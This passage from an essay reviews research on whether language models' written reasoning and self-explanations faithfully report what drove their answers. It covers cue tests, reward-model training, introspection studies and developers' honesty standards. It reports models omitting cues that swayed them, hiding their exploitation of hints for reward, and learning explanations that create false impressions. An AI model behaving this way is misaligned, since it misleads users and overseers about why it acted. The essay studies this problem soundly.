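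Choosing the best of 16 responses would probably raise accuracy even without cheating, so it is more informative to compare results on the same problems with and without the solution. Ferreira and colleagues made this kind of comparison for models they had trained on the reward model's preferences, using algebra problems and a task about gender stereotypes. In seven of eight comparisons, the forbidden information affected the answers more than it had before training, without a matching increase in how often the models mentioned it.

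As a remedy, they also reran each problem without the forbidden information and told the reward model whether the answer had changed. This reduced the misleading explanations. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the study shows how approval can reward false explanations, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

### The cue test

Researchers usually test a model's explanation of its own answer by checking whether it mentions an influence they have added themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its explanation mentions the professor. The bank could run a similar test by deleting the manager's note and resubmitting the application. If the model then approved the loan, an explanation that cited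 only income would have omitted the note's effect on the original decision.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. Those models predated today's reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

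Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The models switched to the cued answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size.

These rates depend heavily on the counting method. Young used two methods. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. The other was a search for key phrases, with unclear cases sent to a panel of three other models.

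| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods probably give such different results for the professor's opinion because most explanations mention it, but only about half treat it as a reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main analysis, nearly double its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The rise from 25% or 39% to about 70% is therefore not evidence of progress.

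Someone who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the cue. By a rough count of key words, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the cue's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. But the reason may simply be that the prompt asked for a choice between four options and not for an explanation of the choice.

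Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with a subtler cue. The inputs raised issues such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and revealed a preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. When an answer took the preferred side, they checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

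All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. They also recorded it less often when the information came from a tool, such as a search of the user's files, than when it was in the user's message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues also measured the share of all answers that followed the preference without recording the decision. For every model, this share was higher when the information came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points. A bank's system would probably find the manager's note by retrieving a file, which would make its trace less likely to mention the note.

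The low rates somewhat overstate the problem. Each question had only two sides, so an answer could match the preference by coincidence, in which case there was no influence to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by using only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue, but they couldn't remove it.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the cue test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. In their own cue tests, three small models didn't mention the cue in at least 80% of cases. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The reasoning therefore contributed to those answers, even though it didn't mention the cue.

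They also sampled many explanations per question and measured how likely it was that at least one of them mentioned the cue. For one model and the professor cue, the chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model had been leaving the cue out for brevity. But the measure rises quickly even when mentions are rare:

chance of at least one mention in k attempts = 1 − (1 − chance in one attempt)^k

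If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 explanations would be 89%. An applicant gets only one letter, so the relevant figure for her is 13%. Extra attempts hardly helped for the cues hidden in the question's data or formatting.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a reason is different from making one up. But if the bank's model refused the loan because of the manager's note, an explanation that mentions only income still misleads the applicant, even if income also played a part.

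A cue can also make the written reasoning matter less to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined 100 examples and found that far fewer of the written steps affected the answer when a cue was present, even in the 37 examples where the model would have given the cued answer without the cue. The trace may still look like ordinary reasoning, so a reader couldn't tell from the text that most of its steps no longer mattered.

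### Do self-explanations help predict behaviour?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that planted cues stop working as a test once models become good enough to resist them. They ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their measure is:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (100% − accuracy without it)

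If observers correctly predict 70% of a model's answers without its explanations and 79% with them, they have gained 9 of the 30 percentage points available, or 30%. Perfect prediction with the explanations would be a gain of 100%, and explanations that made predictions worse would give a negative number.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases were short profiles of people such as patients, employees and bank customers, taken from real datasets, and the profiles in each pair differed in at most two features. Five language models served as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains from 11% to 37%. The results were similar when the observers saw reasoning traces instead.

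A model's own explanations also helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be true, but a simpler account also fits. A model that has learned to treat age as important for heart disease will tend both to write that age matters and to change its answer when the age changes. Its explanation can then predict its behaviour even if the model has observed nothing about its own computation.

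About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after seeing them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have expected it to carry on again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

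That case, which looks like a concealed bias, wasn't typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, a change in education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures occurred because complicated criteria are hard to put into words.

A refused loan applicant needs to know which specific change would have got her the loan. One can ask the model for such a change and then submit the altered application in a new conversation, where the earlier refusal can't influence the result. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes this test and calls the models' suggestions unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models more often name a change that works. It also finds that with a prompt built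 around giving a rationale, the suggested changes were smaller and closer to the evidence people would cite, but worked less often.

### Training models to report accurately

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to report accurately on how they make decisions. Researchers first trained two models to make choices by weighing several attributes, with weights picked at random so that the models couldn't guess them from common sense. When asked in a separate conversation how heavily they had weighed each attribute, the models gave reports that correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect correlation. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 in new subject areas. The models also reported more accurately on weights that the researchers hadn't trained into them.

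The researchers acknowledged that the models may have learned facts about themselves instead of learning to monitor their decisions. A loan officer can know that she generally cares a lot about debt, and say so, without noticing that a colleague's note swayed her in a particular case. This kind of knowledge helps a developer who wants to know a model's habits, but it does little for someone disputing a single refusal.

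A stricter standard requires a model's report to depend on the internal state it describes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests this by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) makes such changes during training. The reports improved, but not for neurons or layers left out of the training, so the models hadn't acquired a general ability to describe their internal states.

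It might be easier to detect a false report than to train a model never to give one. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compared the parts of the network that mattered for a decision with those that mattered for the report about it. The overlap was significantly greater in models whose reports were accurate. So far this holds only in one restricted setting. If it held more widely, auditors could use the overlap to check a report without interpreting its content. Such checks would be more useful now that the written reasoning of some recent models has become harder for people to read.

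### Do reasoning traces help people spot wrong answers?

In May 2026, Palod and colleagues reported a test of how people use these explanations. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each kind of explanation, and gave each person eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

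| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Later argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Later arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support their conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The conclusion fits the one-sided later argument slightly better.

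People judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw arguments on both sides, as one might expect from Miller's case for showing evidence instead of recommendations. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the advantage over seeing no explanation is roughly seven judgments, and the main text reports no significance tests. The study is good evidence that none of these explanations makes people's judgments reliable, since people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even with arguments on both sides.

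Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided later arguments (83%), compared with 56.5% for the traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the later arguments and had no part in the reasoning behind the answers.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training and treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave, lists honesty among its core values. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage that tells Claude not to tell even white lies, such as praising a gift it dislikes. Honesty is not formally one of the constitution's absolute rules, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. A model that followed this standard would not knowingly give a user a false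 reason for an answer just because it sounded kinder.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions among the ways to limit harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI also measured its models' overall compliance with the Model Spec, which was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and reports improvements in honesty and transparency. Some of the rise is expected because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. An overall compliance rate can't show whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones.

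Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement, in its report on the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. At that point, Anthropic couldn't properly measure the faithfulness it was asking for.

A rule against lying also doesn't prevent all false explanations, because lying means saying something you believe to be false. A model may say that it added two numbers by carrying digits because textbooks describe addition that way. If nothing in its network represents that description as false, the model could give the wrong account without breaking the rule.

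### Is it deception if nobody intended it?

The cue tests give some reason to doubt that models are hiding misconduct. If they were, they would probably leave out the most incriminating cues, but in Young's tests they mentioned unauthorised access to the answers more often than any other cue. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. However, Young reports that when models learned to exploit hints for reward during Chen and colleagues' training, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

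An unfaithful self-explanation misleads anyone who believes it, but whether it is also deceptive depends on how it came about. The textbook account of addition is simply a mistake. The silence about the math book is different, because a response that uses the forbidden solution keeps its full reward only if the scorer doesn't find out. Training that favours such responses selects them for creating a false impression, much as the bank's program kept whichever letters drew the fewest complaints. It seems right to call the result deceptive, even though nobody at the company wanted to create a false impression.

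People are to blame when a language model gives false reasons for its answers, since it is unclear whether the model can intend anything. A developer who had never heard of the problem could call it an accident. But researchers have been publishing evidence of it since 2023, so a company that still trains its models on approval without testing whether their stated reasons are true is at least negligent.
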